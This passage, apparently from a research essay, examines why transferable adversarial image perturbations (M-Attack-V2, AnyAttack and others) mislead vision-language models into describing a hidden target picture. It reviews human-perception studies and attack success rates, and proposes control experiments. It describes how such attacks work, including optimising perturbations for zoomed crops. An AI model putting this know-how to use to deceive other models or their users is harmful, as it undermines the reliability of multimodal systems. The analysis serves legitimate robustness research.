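A faint copy of the target at 6–20% strength leaves the source picture dominant. Someone who noticed the copy would describe the source with a trace of something else in it. Some victim models do give mixed answers. At a budget of 30, Claude 3 described the altered turtle as an old cannon under water, and at 70 Gemini reported a turtle in a red jacket firing a cannon. But when a victim describes only the target, a faint copy is a harder explanation to defend, because it would have to outweigh the rest of the picture. Shared non-robust features explain this more easily, since a feature can strongly affect an embedding even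 if it hardly changes the picture's appearance.

### What people see

Zhao and colleagues designed their studies to measure how noticeable the changes are, but the results also put an upper limit on how often people could have recognised the target. In the first study, people flagged 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8, but only 2% and 7% of the clean pictures, so they probably did notice a change in most of the attacked images they flagged.

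Participants who recognised a second picture in an image would presumably have called it altered, so they could have recognised the target in at most about 42% of the images at a budget of 16. At that budget, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 88% of the descriptions contained at least half of the target's keywords. If the images in the two tests were similar, then in nearly half of all cases the model's description included much of the target's content and people noticed no change.

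The gap is wider at a budget of 8, where people flagged fewer images and the attack still succeeded on 98% of images against Grok 4.7. This is the strongest evidence that the perturbation does not paint a recognisable picture of the target, but it is not conclusive. The study used only 25 altered pictures at a time, and participants did not know what the target might be. People sometimes see a faint shape only after being told what to look for.

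The second study, in which people picked AnyAttack's images as altered most often and M-Attack's least, is weaker evidence on this question. All the pictures were altered, but participants believed that half were clean and had to pick exactly half. The results therefore rank the attacks without showing how often people would notice each one. M-Attack transfers better than AnyAttack, so conspicuous changes are not what makes an attack transfer. But AnyAttack's pattern may stand out without looking like anything, so people could notice it without recognising the target.

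Older experiments came closer to testing whether people can see the target in the image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes one in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer had given. They scored well above chance on most of the images. This suggests that people can pick up some of what a classifier responds to, although choosing from a list is much easier than naming the content unprompted. The scores could also come from a vague resemblance in colour or texture.

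Fort and Lakshminarayanan cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans*, in which adversarial images partly misled people who saw them very briefly. The effect disappeared with longer viewing. Some of the patterns may therefore affect human vision too, but the strong claim requires a picture of the target that remains visible on closer inspection.

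### Different victims and different source pictures

The images that Zhao and colleagues made with two 14-pixel CLIP encoders nearly always fooled GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but seldom fooled Claude 3.7, which can describe ordinary photographs well. If any capable model could recognise the target, the images should work about equally well on all three. If Claude 3.7 loses fine detail when it processes images, the target could still be painted into them, but not every capable model would see it. If the images instead work through non-robust features that models share, we should expect uneven results like these, since models with different encoders should share fewer of those features.

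OpenAI's o3 also failed to distinguish the perturbation from real content, even though it can enlarge parts of an image while it reasons. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pictures with o3. In one example, o3 described the central area as unclear and zoomed in on it, but its answer was still close to the target. Both explanations can account for this, because the attack optimises the perturbation to work in enlarged crops.

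A more direct test is to add the perturbation to a different source picture. If the perturbation is a faint picture of a cat, that faint cat should still be there in the new picture. But M-Attack's perturbations almost never worked on new pictures in the universal-perturbation tests, so the victim model was responding to more than the perturbation alone.

The target might still be visible in the combination of source and perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give clear examples from their attack-resistant classifier, at budgets of up to 128. The attack turned a pear into apples by drawing an edge that divided the fruit in two, and turned a cloud into a mountain by reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Neither perturbation would make sense on another photograph. M-Attack's perturbations could work in a similar way at a much smaller budget, in which case the whole altered picture would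 resemble the target even though the perturbation alone would not.

A universal perturbation cannot rely on one source picture, so it is a better place to look for an image that is recognizable on its own. But what a person sees in the perturbation may not match what the encoders respond to, as the building-like patterns in X-Transfer showed.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a simple readout on each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked the network's final output at a budget of 8. The readouts from most layers still predicted the original category, and the target's probability rose only in the last few. If the attack had drawn features of the target, such as wheels and doors, on a picture of a dog, earlier layers should have responded to them too. This result is for an ordinary attack on the model itself, without the crops or multiple encoders that help transfer.

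### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest control is to overlay a low-contrast copy of the target on the source at a budget of 16, without using any surrogate model, and show the result to the same victim models. If this succeeded nearly as often as M-Attack, painting the target would be enough. If it almost never succeeded, the optimisation must be contributing something besides a faint picture. The overlay's average change should also match M-Attack's, since a full-strength overlay could alter the image more than M-Attack does within the same limit.

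A second control is to ask people about the target instead of about tampering. Participants could first describe the altered picture freely, then choose which of two photographs was the target. The most informative comparison would be between images that fooled the victim model and images from the same attack that did not. If people chose correctly no more often for the images that fooled the model, visible shapes would be a poor explanation of transfer. Both sets of images would need the same proportion of neat, central targets.

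Mirroring the perturbation before adding it to the source image would test how much the attack depends on the exact alignment between them. A faint picture of a dog still shows a dog when mirrored, so the attack should still work if the perturbation contains such a picture, but should fail if it relies on the source's edges and shadows. The experimenter could also repeat the layer-by-layer test on M-Attack's images, using an encoder that was not a surrogate. If the perturbation contains shapes from the target, they should affect that encoder's early and middle layers as well as its final one.

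An experimenter could apply the training test by Ilyas and colleagues by training a new encoder on altered pictures paired with captions of their targets, then testing it on ordinary photographs. If the encoder learned to match the photographs with the right captions, the perturbations would have to contain real features of the targets and not just exploit blind spots of the surrogates. The experimenter would still need to show people the same pictures to find out whether those features were visible.
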